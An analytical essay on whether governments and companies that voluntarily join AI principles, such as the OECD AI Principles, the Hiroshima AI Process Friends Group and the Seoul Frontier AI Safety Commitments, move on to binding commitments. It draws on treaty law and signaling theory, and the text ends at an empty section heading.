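# Joining AI principles as a non-member: does voluntary adherence lead to binding commitments?

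## What adherence is and what makes a commitment binding

Adherence is a formal declaration by a government that it supports a non-binding international text and will try to follow it. Governments can use it to join principles on artificial intelligence (AI) that other countries wrote. Saudi Arabia adhered to the OECD AI Principles in June 2025 through its data and AI authority, SDAIA. According to the Saudi Gazette article *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), it was one of ten non-OECD countries to have done so.

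The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries whose governments compare policies and agree on common standards. Its governing Council set out ten AI principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it revised in 2023 and 2024. Five describe in general terms what makes AI trustworthy, including transparency, safety and accountability. The other five advise governments on matters such as research funding, regulation and preparing workers for change.

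In June 2025 Saudi Arabia became an "Adherent" to the principles, a status that members and non-members share. The Council recommends that Adherents promote and implement the principles, so its advice now covers Saudi Arabia on the same terms as France or Japan. Saudi Arabia took on no treaty obligation, no court or foreign government gained the right to hold it to the principles, and adherence by itself changed no Saudi law. Saudi Arabia later also joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

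The OECD can make legally binding rules through Decisions of the Council. According to the OECD's notes to the text, a Decision binds every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts it. Recommendations are not legally binding. They represent "a political commitment to the principles they contain", and the OECD expects Adherents to do their best to implement them. The choice of form determines legal force, not content. The Council could have put much the same ten principles into a Decision in 2019, and its members would then have been legally bound by them.

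Countries and companies have joined two other AI texts in a similar way. In 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part) began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the process. The second text came from the AI summits, a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models).

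### Between a press statement and a treaty in force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the parties must also intend to create legal rights and duties, and states often call a text a "declaration" to show that they have no such intention.

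A government can show support for responsible AI in several ways, which differ greatly in legal weight. The weakest is a press statement, which ties it to no particular text. Adherence goes somewhat further because the government endorses specific wording and accepts a public expectation that it will make an effort, but it still has no legal obligation.

Signing a treaty is a legal act, but usually an incomplete one, because states often sign first and consent to be bound later. Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, calls a signature that leaves the state free to decide whether to consent a "simple signature". Such a signature does not bind the state to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (IAEA, *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*). Adherence to an OECD Recommendation carries no equivalent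 duty, so even a treaty signature that a parliament never follows up has more legal effect than full adherence to the AI Principles.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound. For a treaty among many states, this normally means depositing a document with the treaty's official keeper, often the United Nations. Accession has the same legal effect, but it is for states joining a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. The obligations may not apply immediately, since many treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention therefore defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty of this kind.

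A state that adheres to a Recommendation takes on no legal duties, because the text contains none. This differs from accession, in which a state accepts the duties in a treaty. The two are easy to confuse because both involve taking up a finished text that the state may not have helped write.

A principle can also become binding without a treaty if a legislature writes it into domestic law. Courts and regulators can then enforce it at home, even though the country still has no obligation to other states to follow it. Companies are more likely to be bound this way, because treaties rarely place duties directly on anyone but states.

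### Obligation, precision and delegation

Lawyers often call texts like the OECD Recommendation "soft law", as opposed to the "hard law" of treaties and statutes. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, notes that the term has no accepted definition but usually covers any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles or other statements of expected behaviour. Breaking such a norm has political but not legal consequences. Shelton considers the term a misnomer, since a non-binding text is not law, and uses it only for convenience.

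The word "binding" combines several properties, and *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three of them. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what the actor must do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or international agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

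Each property comes in degrees and can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the parties gave almost no authority to anyone else. The governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, ruled out legal force but wrote moderately precise terms. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can test whether a more legalized rule is better obeyed. A score on their scale therefore doesn't show whether a commitment is kept.

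The table below applies their indicators to the three AI texts. The scores are judgements, and they describe what a joiner accepts by joining.

| | OECD AI Principles | Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Governments, inside or outside the OECD | Governments, most of them outside the G7 | Companies |
| Who admits or lists them | The OECD, which invites all countries to adhere | Japan, which leads the group and publishes the list | The UK and South Korean governments, which announced the first 16 |
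| What joiners must do | Do their best to implement ten principles | Support the "spirit" of the process; any further action is voluntary | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and act on it |
| Obligation | Low | Very low | Low |
| Precision | Low | Very low | Moderate |
| Delegation | Low: an OECD committee gives guidance and reports on implementation | None over countries | Very low: companies choose how far outsiders take part |

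None of the three creates a legal obligation, but their weaknesses differ. The OECD text is long and still leaves governments wide discretion. They "should consider" long-term public investment in AI research, and they should review and adapt their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate". A government that reviewed its rules and left them unchanged could fairly say it had complied. The OECD text has stronger oversight provisions than the other two. The Council instructs its Digital Policy Committee to develop practical guidance, run a forum where governments exchange experience, and report on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that Adherents as a group were implementing the Recommendation, but nothing in the text gives it the power to rule on a single country.

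Members of the Friends Group commit to less. Hiroshima AI Process' *Supporters*, a page by Japan's communications ministry, describes a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports that Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, went further at the launch and said members would work to implement the guiding principles and the code of conduct. But the code addresses organisations that develop advanced AI, so a country that hosts no such developers could hardly break it. The group had 66 members by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo and agreed on an action plan for the coming year. The Hiroshima AI Process (2026) describes the plan as a set of voluntary initiatives. The G7 created a mechanism, hosted by the OECD, for checking compliance with the code. According to the Hiroshima AI Process' *News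 & Updates*, it covers organisations that voluntarily commit to the code. Member countries do not report on themselves through it.

The companies in Seoul accepted the most definite terms. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in the policy collection AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework must explain how the company will measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, and anyone can check whether and when it was published. It must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. However, each company sets its own thresholds, which weakens the commitment. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and must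 explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, "if at all", but no outside body has authority to decide that it has crossed a threshold.

Some legal scholars reject this kind of grading. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats legality as a yes-or-no matter in which an agreement is either a contract or a pledge. Raustiala does allow degrees in how much an agreement demands and how closely anyone monitors it, but keeps both separate from legal status. On that view, all three AI texts are non-binding. The objection is sound as far as obligation goes, and it guards against treating a detailed pledge or a busy secretariat as partly law. The scale of Abbott and colleagues remains useful for the narrower purpose of tracking changes that a yes-or-no test does not record, since a text can gain precision or oversight for years while its legal status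 stays the same.

### What companies and governments each signed in Seoul

The Seoul summit produced several documents with similar names, but only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were made by companies. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints the texts that governments agreed in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which Saudi Arabia joined although it had not joined the Declaration. Neither text is a treaty or makes the governments guarantors of the companies' pledges. In the Declaration, the leaders only "note" the Commitments.

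The two sets of signatories do not match by country either. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, was among the 16 companies. China joined the safety discussions in Seoul, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory to the Ministerial Statement. A company's signature is therefore not reliable evidence of its government's position. The company list has also stayed open, and in February 2025 the UK government recorded additional organisations on its official page for the commitments (2024).

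A company pledge can still influence what states later require. In Seoul, ministers recognised their own role in establishing frameworks for managing frontier AI risks in their jurisdictions. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The companies were due to publish their own thresholds by then, which would give officials examples to copy, tighten or reject. Shelton observes that non-binding norms can serve as a model for domestic legislation. A safety framework that several large developers already follow is an obvious candidate, because the industry has shown it can produce one.

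Voluntary commitments could also delay binding rules, because a government that can point to a voluntary scheme has an easy reason to put off a law. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, left open whether an earlier set of voluntary promises, which leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

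### Two explanations for joining

One explanation for all this joining is that it is a step towards obligation. On this account, governments and companies start with a text that requires little of them, build the offices and habits needed to follow it, and later find a treaty or statute easier to accept. Abbott and colleagues describe how non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what states do and what they expect of one another, until customary law or a more binding agreement follows. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states followed with a binding covenant on civil and political rights. However, they do not claim that non-binding texts generally become binding, and they point out that in monetary affairs legal commitment seems to have declined when countries gave up fixed exchange rates. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the computer scientist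 Yoshua Bengio called the Seoul commitments an important step forward that would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The other explanation is that joining requires so little that both sincere and insincere parties do it, so observers learn little from it. Critics immediately raised this concern about the companies. In TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the security engineer Joseph Thacker noted that the commitments mentioned no consequences, and Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what is dangerous and what to do about it. The same doubt applies to governments, perhaps more strongly, because the texts they join are vaguer.

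Both explanations can be right about different joiners. In its account of the Seoul summit, the UK government wrote that leading developers would publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so". That part of the pledge required almost no new work from companies that had already published one, while the others had to write down, within about nine months, the conditions under which they would stop building a model.

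## Cheap signal or first step: the two explanations and what each predicts

The two explanations differ over whether joining makes a government more willing to accept binding rules on AI. On the cheap-signal account, an unwilling government is just as unwilling after it joins, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from a willing one. On the first-step account, it becomes more willing because its officials learn something, face new pressure or gain something they do not want to lose. Both accounts can be true of the same country. Outsiders might learn nothing from a pledge when it is announced, but the pledge could still affect what the government does five years later.

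### The cheap-signal argument

Suppose every government is either willing or unwilling to accept binding rules on AI, and outsiders cannot tell which. Some unwilling governments fully intend to follow the voluntary principles they join but do not want a treaty. Joining brings a benefit, *b*, which might include a better reputation, a seat on a committee and more interest from investors. It also imposes a burden, which is *c1* for a willing government and *c2* for an unwilling one.

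A government joins if the benefit is at least as large as its cost. According to the cheap-signal argument, voluntary principles bring a benefit larger than both costs, so willing and unwilling governments all join. An observer who finds a country on the list then learns nothing about whether it would accept binding rules. Joining separates the two groups only if

*c1* ≤ *b* < *c2*,

that is, if the benefit covers the cost to the willing but not the cost to the unwilling.

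For example, suppose the benefit of joining is 10 and the paperwork is a burden of 2 for every government. An unwilling government also risks embarrassment if someone notices that it has done nothing. If the embarrassment would be a loss of 20 and the chance of discovery is 10%, its expected loss is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4, which is less than the benefit, so both groups join. If regular reviews of each country raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected loss for the unwilling would be 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, and they would stay out.

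Raising the cost of joining for everyone works less well than widening the gap between the costs to the willing and the unwilling. With the original costs of 2 and 4, an entry fee of 7 would separate the groups, because joining would cost the willing 9 in total and the unwilling 11. But both groups would still join at a fee of 5, and neither would join at a fee of 9.

This reasoning comes from labour economics, where Spence (1973) asked in *Job Market Signaling* how employers can identify productive applicants before hiring them. In the paper's main example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y\** raises a worker's wage by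 1. That is worthwhile for the less productive worker only if *y\** is below 1, and for the more productive worker if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even though studying makes nobody more productive in this example. If the threshold were 0.5, both types would reach it and the employer could not tell them apart.

Spence calls it a critical assumption that sending the signal takes less money or effort for people with more of the hidden quality. He also points out that a characteristic can be informative for some jobs and not others. Adherence might likewise be decent evidence that a government can staff an AI office but poor evidence that it would let an international body judge its conduct.

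A signal often only partly reveals which countries are willing to accept binding rules, because the burden of sending it varies among both willing and unwilling countries. Suppose 50 of 100 countries are willing and all 50 join. The more of the other 50 that also join, the less an observer learns from seeing a country join.

| Unwilling countries that join | Total joiners | Chance that a joiner is willing |
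|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 45 of 50 | 95 | 53% |
| 15 of 50 | 65 | 77% |
| 0 of 50 | 50 | 100% |

Before seeing the list, the observer would have put the chance that any given country was willing to accept a treaty at 50%. If every country joins, the estimate stays at 50%. If all the willing countries and 30% of the unwilling ones join, the estimate for a joiner rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 77%. The estimate also depends on how many countries were willing to begin with. If only 20 of the 100 countries were willing, and 30% of the other 80 joined, the chance that a joiner is willing would be 20/(20 + 24), or about 45%. A list that excludes most unwilling countries can therefore still consist mostly of countries that would refuse a treaty.

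The model's weakest premise is that every government benefits equally from joining. A government known for surveillance may gain more from appearing on a respectable list than one with a good reputation, and might join even if joining demanded a lot of it. The reputational benefit also depends on who else has joined. Once nearly every country is on the list, membership no longer improves anyone's standing, although the remaining governments may still join to avoid looking suspicious.

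### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways governments can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by putting themselves in a position where domestic audiences will punish them if they do not follow through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with proposing in the 1950s that states tie their hands to make their commitments more credible.

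A sunk cost works like the entry fee in the example above. Willing and unwilling governments both pay it, so it distinguishes them only if the willing ones value the result more or can pay more easily. Tying hands is more selective because it penalizes only governments that break their word. Founding and funding an AI safety institute before joining would be a sunk cost. Promising parliament a bill by a given date would tie a government's hands if voters or legislators cared.

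Adherence to the OECD AI Principles does little to sink costs or tie hands. It requires no large payment, and the wording is loose enough that critics would struggle to prove a breach. The Seoul commitments tie companies' hands somewhat more because they set a checkable deadline. Slantchev argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. A safety framework can do both on a smaller scale, since the company pays staff to write it and critics can then hold the company to the text.

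### When a free statement still carries information

A signal can be informative even when sending it places no burden on the sender. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose response affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and that more information gets through when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

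Suppose that countries' willingness to accept binding rules is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that every government wants others to think it is 10 points more willing than it is. Nobody would believe an exact score, because every government would inflate its own. But others could believe a rough message of "low" from countries below 30 and "high" from the rest. They would treat a "low" country as a 15 and a "high" country as a 65, the averages of the two ranges. A country at 20 would like to pass for a 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65. It would therefore truthfully say "low", since saying "high" would bring demands it does not want to meet. If governments wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two messages would no longer be believable.

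Joining a voluntary list is at best a rough signal that a government is willing to accept binding commitments. The signal is believable only if the government would be worse off when others overestimated its willingness. An Adherent in that position would probably just be invited to treaty talks, which it can decline, so it has little reason to be honest.

Reputation may do more to make adherence credible. Spence deliberately studied applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, whereas governments deal with each other for decades. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites work by Anne Sartori on how a state's need to protect its reputation in bargaining makes its threats credible, and the same could hold for its promises. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, agree that a state known for keeping its word can get more in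 return for its promises. But they note that states have thousands of legal commitments, and that a state's reputation for compliance is unlikely to depend on any one of them. Failing to follow non-binding AI principles would presumably affect that reputation even less.

### How a voluntary text could lead to binding rules

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars behind the scale of obligation, precision and delegation, wrote that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization", but that it is often "preferable on its own terms" (quoted in Shaffer and Pollack, *Hard vs. Soft Law*, 2010). Anyone who claims that joining is a first step therefore has to explain how it leads to binding commitments, and there are at least five possible mechanisms.

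The simplest route from adherence to binding commitments is a condition of entry. If a body admits only countries that have adhered, as GPAI does, governments will adhere in order to get in, and the body can add requirements later. This can lead to binding rules only if membership is valuable enough that governments will do extra work for it, the body turns away those that do not qualify, and some later stage imposes legal obligations. Valuable membership also makes adherence a worse signal of willingness to be bound, because it gives unwilling governments more reason to adhere too.

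People who draft treaties and laws may also borrow from the voluntary text. This saves them work, and countries that already accept the wording have less to argue about. In Guzman and Meyer's example from nuclear trade, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a binding but vague duty to control exports, and the non-binding guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, spell out what that duty requires. But adopting a shared definition does not create a duty to regulate. One country can regulate AI systems strictly while another leaves them alone, even if both define them the same way. Countries can also borrow without joining, since any legislature can copy a published text. Borrowing therefore supports the first-step account of *joining* only if Adherents copy more, or accept the resulting treaty more readily, than similar countries that never joined.

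Reporting could also push governments to act by exposing those that do little. Raustiala (2010) notes in *Information and International Agreements* that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. Reports can help only if they cover countries individually, if someone outside the government checks them, and if a government that comes out badly has a reason to care. The OECD's 2024 finding that Adherents as a group were implementing the AI Principles was unlikely to embarrass any one of them. In the example above, tougher reporting raises the chance of discovery. It would push existing members to do more and make membership a better signal, but it would also discourage unwilling governments from joining, the ones a first step would most need to reach.

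The next mechanism works inside a country. Once a government has adhered, an official who wants an AI law can cite the principles in a budget request, and a campaign group can ask why the government has not acted on them. Shaffer and Pollack say one advantage of soft law is that government agencies, business associations and campaign groups can use it directly. They add that domestic laws implementing a treaty give domestic groups new tools, which makes violating the treaty more politically damaging. A voluntary text gives these groups much less. It matters only if someone in the country already wants binding rules, is free to say so, and can find wording specific enough to quote against the government.

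Who in the government joined also matters. Guzman and Meyer point out that lower-ranking officials who know the subject can often conclude a soft-law agreement without the procedures required for a binding one. That makes joining quick, but it may leave the commitment with a single agency that has no power to pass a law and little influence over the ministries that do.

Finally, governments may learn that binding rules are less burdensome than they feared. Suppose a rule would bring a country a benefit of 10, but its officials think the burden of complying is equally likely to be 4 or 20. The expected burden is 12, so they refuse. If they try the rule voluntarily and the burden turns out to be 4, they can accept a binding version, but if it turns out to be 20, they will refuse more firmly than before. Learning therefore leads to binding commitments only when governments were reluctant because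 they were uncertain and the trial goes well. A trial will not persuade a government that already understands a treaty and dislikes its purpose.

Shaffer and Pollack describe constructivists, who hold that states form their interests partly through contact with each other. On that view, years of meetings about trustworthy AI could change what officials want as well as what they know. This is plausible but hard to test, because officials who have only learned the vocabulary may for a long time sound the same as officials who have changed their minds.

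Binding rules can also develop without a voluntary stage. Shaffer and Pollack mention framework agreements, which are general but binding from the start, and which the parties make more detailed over time. If AI rules developed this way, many Adherents might end up with obligations even though their adherence had contributed nothing.

### Why states might stop at the voluntary stage

A voluntary text may give governments an excuse to put off binding rules. States may also choose a voluntary text because they want to be able to leave it. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states use informal agreements to avoid visible national pledges and the political obstacles of ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to remain free to modify or renounce what they agreed. States use them for serious matters too, such as ending the Cuban missile crisis.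 On this view, a government that joins a non-binding text has already considered being bound and decided against it.

Guzman and Meyer doubt that ratification explains much. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that could block a treaty, and in British-style parliamentary systems the executive normally controls parliament. Even a US president can conclude some binding agreements without Congress. Their own explanation starts from the losses caused by broken promises. When a company breaks a contract at home, a court can order it to pay damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers, but that loss doesn't compensate anyone. A stronger promise prevents some violations and makes the remaining ones more damaging.

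Suppose two states jointly gain 10 whenever they keep an agreement. They would keep a voluntary agreement 70% of the time and a treaty 80% of the time, and a breach would lose them 2 in reputation under the voluntary agreement and 12 under the treaty. The voluntary agreement is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 and the treaty 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so they are better off without the treaty. More familiarity with the subject would not change that unless it changed these numbers. If the treaty raised compliance to 95%, it would be worth 8.9 and they should sign it. A more exact version of the first-step account is therefore that experience with voluntary rules leads to a treaty if it makes states more confident that they and their partners would comply.

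States may also prefer soft law because they expect the rules to need changing. Guzman and Meyer describe how the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India without first going to the group, and in September 2008 the group gave way, although many members objected. Because the guidelines were not binding, it was easier for a powerful state to break with the old policy and bring the others along. Governments that expect AI to change quickly might value the same flexibility, particularly if they are powerful enough to expect others to follow them.

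The growth of non-binding agreements is consistent with the idea that voluntary commitments substitute for binding ones. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) built two databases with more than 3,000 non-binding agreements made by the United States, and concluded that these increasingly overshadow the country's binding ones. That makes it harder to regard soft law as a temporary stage. But it does not show that each voluntary agreement displaced a treaty, because in many cases the alternative may have been no agreement. For AI, substitution is a convincing explanation only where a treaty or law was realistically available and someone used the voluntary text as a reason not to adopt one.

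Rival states can use soft law against binding law more directly. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with existing rules sometimes promote new ones to undermine them. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. They expect soft and hard law to build on each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree, especially over who gains and who loses. If they are right, whether a voluntary AI text leads to binding rules may depend less on how many countries join it than on whether the largest AI powers want the same rules.

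Governments that prefer soft law may still care about their commitments. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, examined global environmental agreements since 1950 and found that those with a larger share of democracies among their members were less likely to be hard law. They argue that democratic leaders expect voters to punish them for breaking a strict treaty, and so choose looser ones. A government may therefore avoid binding obligations because it would have to take them seriously, while one that faces no such pressure may sign them without much thought. This complicates the cheap-signal account, which treats reluctance to be bound as the trait to worry about.

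States can also follow a treaty's rules for years without being legally bound by them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides still followed its rules voluntarily for several years, each on condition that the other did the same. Restraint was worthwhile for each side because it could respond if the other stopped. The AI Principles lack this pressure, since a government that ignores them does not give the others a reason to ignore them too.

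### Shallow demands and the selection effect

Even if nearly all Adherents followed the AI Principles, this might be only weak evidence for the first-step account. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states often comply with international agreements because the agreements require little that they would not have done anyway. Other researchers had found that states mostly comply even when there is little enforcement, and had concluded that future agreements could do without much of it. The paper accepts that compliance is generally high but rejects that conclusion.

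Shaffer and Pollack cite Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. If a text says each country should spend at least $1 million a year on AI research, and every member already spends $5 million, compliance is perfect but the text has changed nothing. If another text says police forces must publish an assessment of every AI system they use, and the share of countries where they do so rises from zero to 60% afterwards, compliance is much lower but the effect is much larger.

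Guzman and Meyer share Raustiala's view that states can demand more substance from each other in exchange for giving up legal force, so a non-binding agreement may change behaviour more than a treaty would. The argument is sound, but it applies only where the parties made that exchange. The OECD text is loosely worded as well as non-binding, which suggests that governments took the flexibility without giving much in return. The Seoul commitments look more like such an exchange, because the companies accepted a checkable task with a deadline.

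Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, called a selection effect. A commitment can appear to have changed behaviour when the countries that joined would have behaved that way anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 countries adhere to a set of AI principles. Within five years, 22 of the 40 Adherents (55%) pass an AI law, but only 12 of the other 60 countries (20%) do. Adherence appears to have nearly tripled the chance of a law.

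But suppose that 30 of the Adherents had already drafted an AI law before they joined, compared with 10 of the other countries. Among countries with a draft, 70% passed a law whether or not they had adhered (21 of 30 Adherents and 7 of 10 others). Among countries without one, 10% did (1 of 10 Adherents and 5 of 50 others). In this example, adherence made no difference. Adherents passed laws more often because countries that already had a draft were more likely to join.

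Selection can also hide a real effect. If governments joined mainly to deflect criticism of their inaction, Adherents would start out behind non-members that didn't join, and a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect of joining. Böhmelt and Butkutė call states' self-selection into agreements "screening" and use "constraining" for an agreement's effect on what states do afterwards. To separate the two, researchers need to know what governments were doing before they joined and to compare them with similar countries that did not join. Several statistical studies of older agreements have tried to do this.

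### Observations that would favour each explanation

Both explanations predict that many countries will join, so the number that have joined does not help to choose between them.

The cheap-signal explanation gains support if:

- countries join at similar rates whether or not they have shown any willingness to regulate AI or accept treaties;
- Adherents that do nothing keep their status and attract little criticism;
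- Adherents pass binding AI laws or ratify AI treaties no more often than similar countries that never joined.

The first-step explanation gains support if:

- governments with no plans for binding rules develop them after joining, and do so more often than similar countries outside;
- parliamentary records or drafting papers show officials using the voluntary text to argue for a law;
- later treaties and laws turn the text's recommendations into duties, instead of borrowing only its definitions;
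- a government that had refused binding rules accepts them and gives its experience with the voluntary text as a reason.

If governments or companies cite a voluntary text when they oppose or delay a law that had a realistic chance of passing, that would be evidence of substitution. It would count against the first-step explanation even if every Adherent followed the principles.

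## How non-members join the OECD AI Principles, and what it brings them

Any government outside the OECD may ask to adhere to the AI Principles. The seventh clause of the Recommendation invites "non-Adherents" to take due account of the text and adhere to it. The clause sets no entry test, fee or deadline, and a country does not have to show that it already follows the principles.

A government accepts the invitation by telling the OECD that it wants to adhere. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee is responsible for the Recommendation, but the Recommendation does not assign it the task of vetting applicants or provide for a Council vote on each country. The OECD may well examine a request under its general procedures before it announces a new Adherent, but the Recommendation contains no criteria for refusing a request.

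Other OECD texts require more of those who join. When Uruguay adhered to the Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises, it had to set up a National Contact Point, an office in its economy ministry that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, adhering also allowed Uruguay to take part in the Investment Committee's work. The AI Recommendation neither requires such an office nor guarantees adherents a place on a committee.

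The Recommendation asks a country that adheres to promote and implement the five general principles, to carry out the five policy recommendations at home and in its dealings with other countries, and to spread the text. How far this obliges the country depends on the verbs used. Treaties normally impose duties with the word "shall". For example, under the AI Convention each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, and a party without such measures is in breach.

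The OECD's ten principles never use the word "shall". Their strongest wording is "should", as in the advice that governments should take steps to ensure a fair transition for workers. A government that ignores this advice breaks no law. For four other measures, the principles recommend only that governments consider them: public investment in AI research, public investment in open datasets and open-source tools, mechanisms such as data trusts for sharing data, and controlled environments for testing AI systems.

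Suppose an official writes a two-page memo on test environments and the minister rejects the idea. The country has still done everything the OECD asked, because the text reads "should consider". If it read "should establish", the country would have gone against the OECD's advice. If it read "shall establish" and were a treaty, the country would be in breach.

Non-member Adherents also support a text that can change without their vote, because only OECD members vote in the Council, which revises it. The Council revised the Recommendation in November 2023 and again in May 2024, adding language on misinformation, environmental sustainability, and overriding or decommissioning AI systems that behave in undesired ways. In a binding text, having no vote would be a serious concession, because a country would be accepting in advance whatever duties other governments might write. The concession is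 small here because the Recommendation is not legally binding.

### Who has joined

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) signed up to the principles (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Colombia became an OECD member in 2020 and Costa Rica in 2021. In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) counted eight non-member adherents in December 2023: the remaining four from 2019, plus Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025.

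| Country | Adhered | Position in the OECD | Position in GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | May 2019 | Accession candidate | Member since before the 2024 merger |
| Brazil | May 2019 | Accession candidate | Member since before the 2024 merger |
| Colombia | May 2019 | Member since 2020 | Member |
| Costa Rica | May 2019 | Member since 2021 | Member |
| Peru | May 2019 | Accession candidate | Not a member |
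| Romania | May 2019 | Accession candidate | Not a member |
| Egypt | By December 2023 | Not a candidate | Not a member |
| Malta | By December 2023 | Not a candidate | Joined in February 2026 |
| Singapore | By December 2023 | Not a candidate | Founding member, 2020 |
| Ukraine | By December 2023 | Asked to join in 2022 | Not a member |
| Saudi Arabia | June 2025 | Not a candidate | Joined in February 2026 |

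At least nine non-member countries have joined, but published totals differ, mainly because some include the European Union. When the OECD (2024) announced the revised principles in May 2024, it counted 47 Adherents: 38 members, eight other countries and the EU. Its overview page still gave 47 in August 2026, apparently without adding Saudi Arabia, which would make 48. The Saudi Gazette's ten non-members could be the eight countries, the EU and Saudi Arabia. However, the newspaper called them "states", which the EU is not, so a tenth country may have joined with little publicity.

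Only nine of the roughly 155 United Nations members outside the OECD, fewer than 6%, have joined since the invitation opened in 2019. This conflicts with the simplest version of the argument that joining is an easy signal, which implies that nearly all governments will join. Since the burden is certainly low, most governments must see little benefit in joining or dislike the association with a club of mostly wealthy countries.

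Many non-members also had other ways to express the same support. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. Saudi Arabia, also a G20 member, had therefore accepted much of the content six years before it adhered in 2025. It was also among the first countries to adopt the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. Adhering to the OECD principles mainly gave Saudi Arabia a formal status, which matters most to governments that want something else from the OECD.

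### OECD membership as a motive

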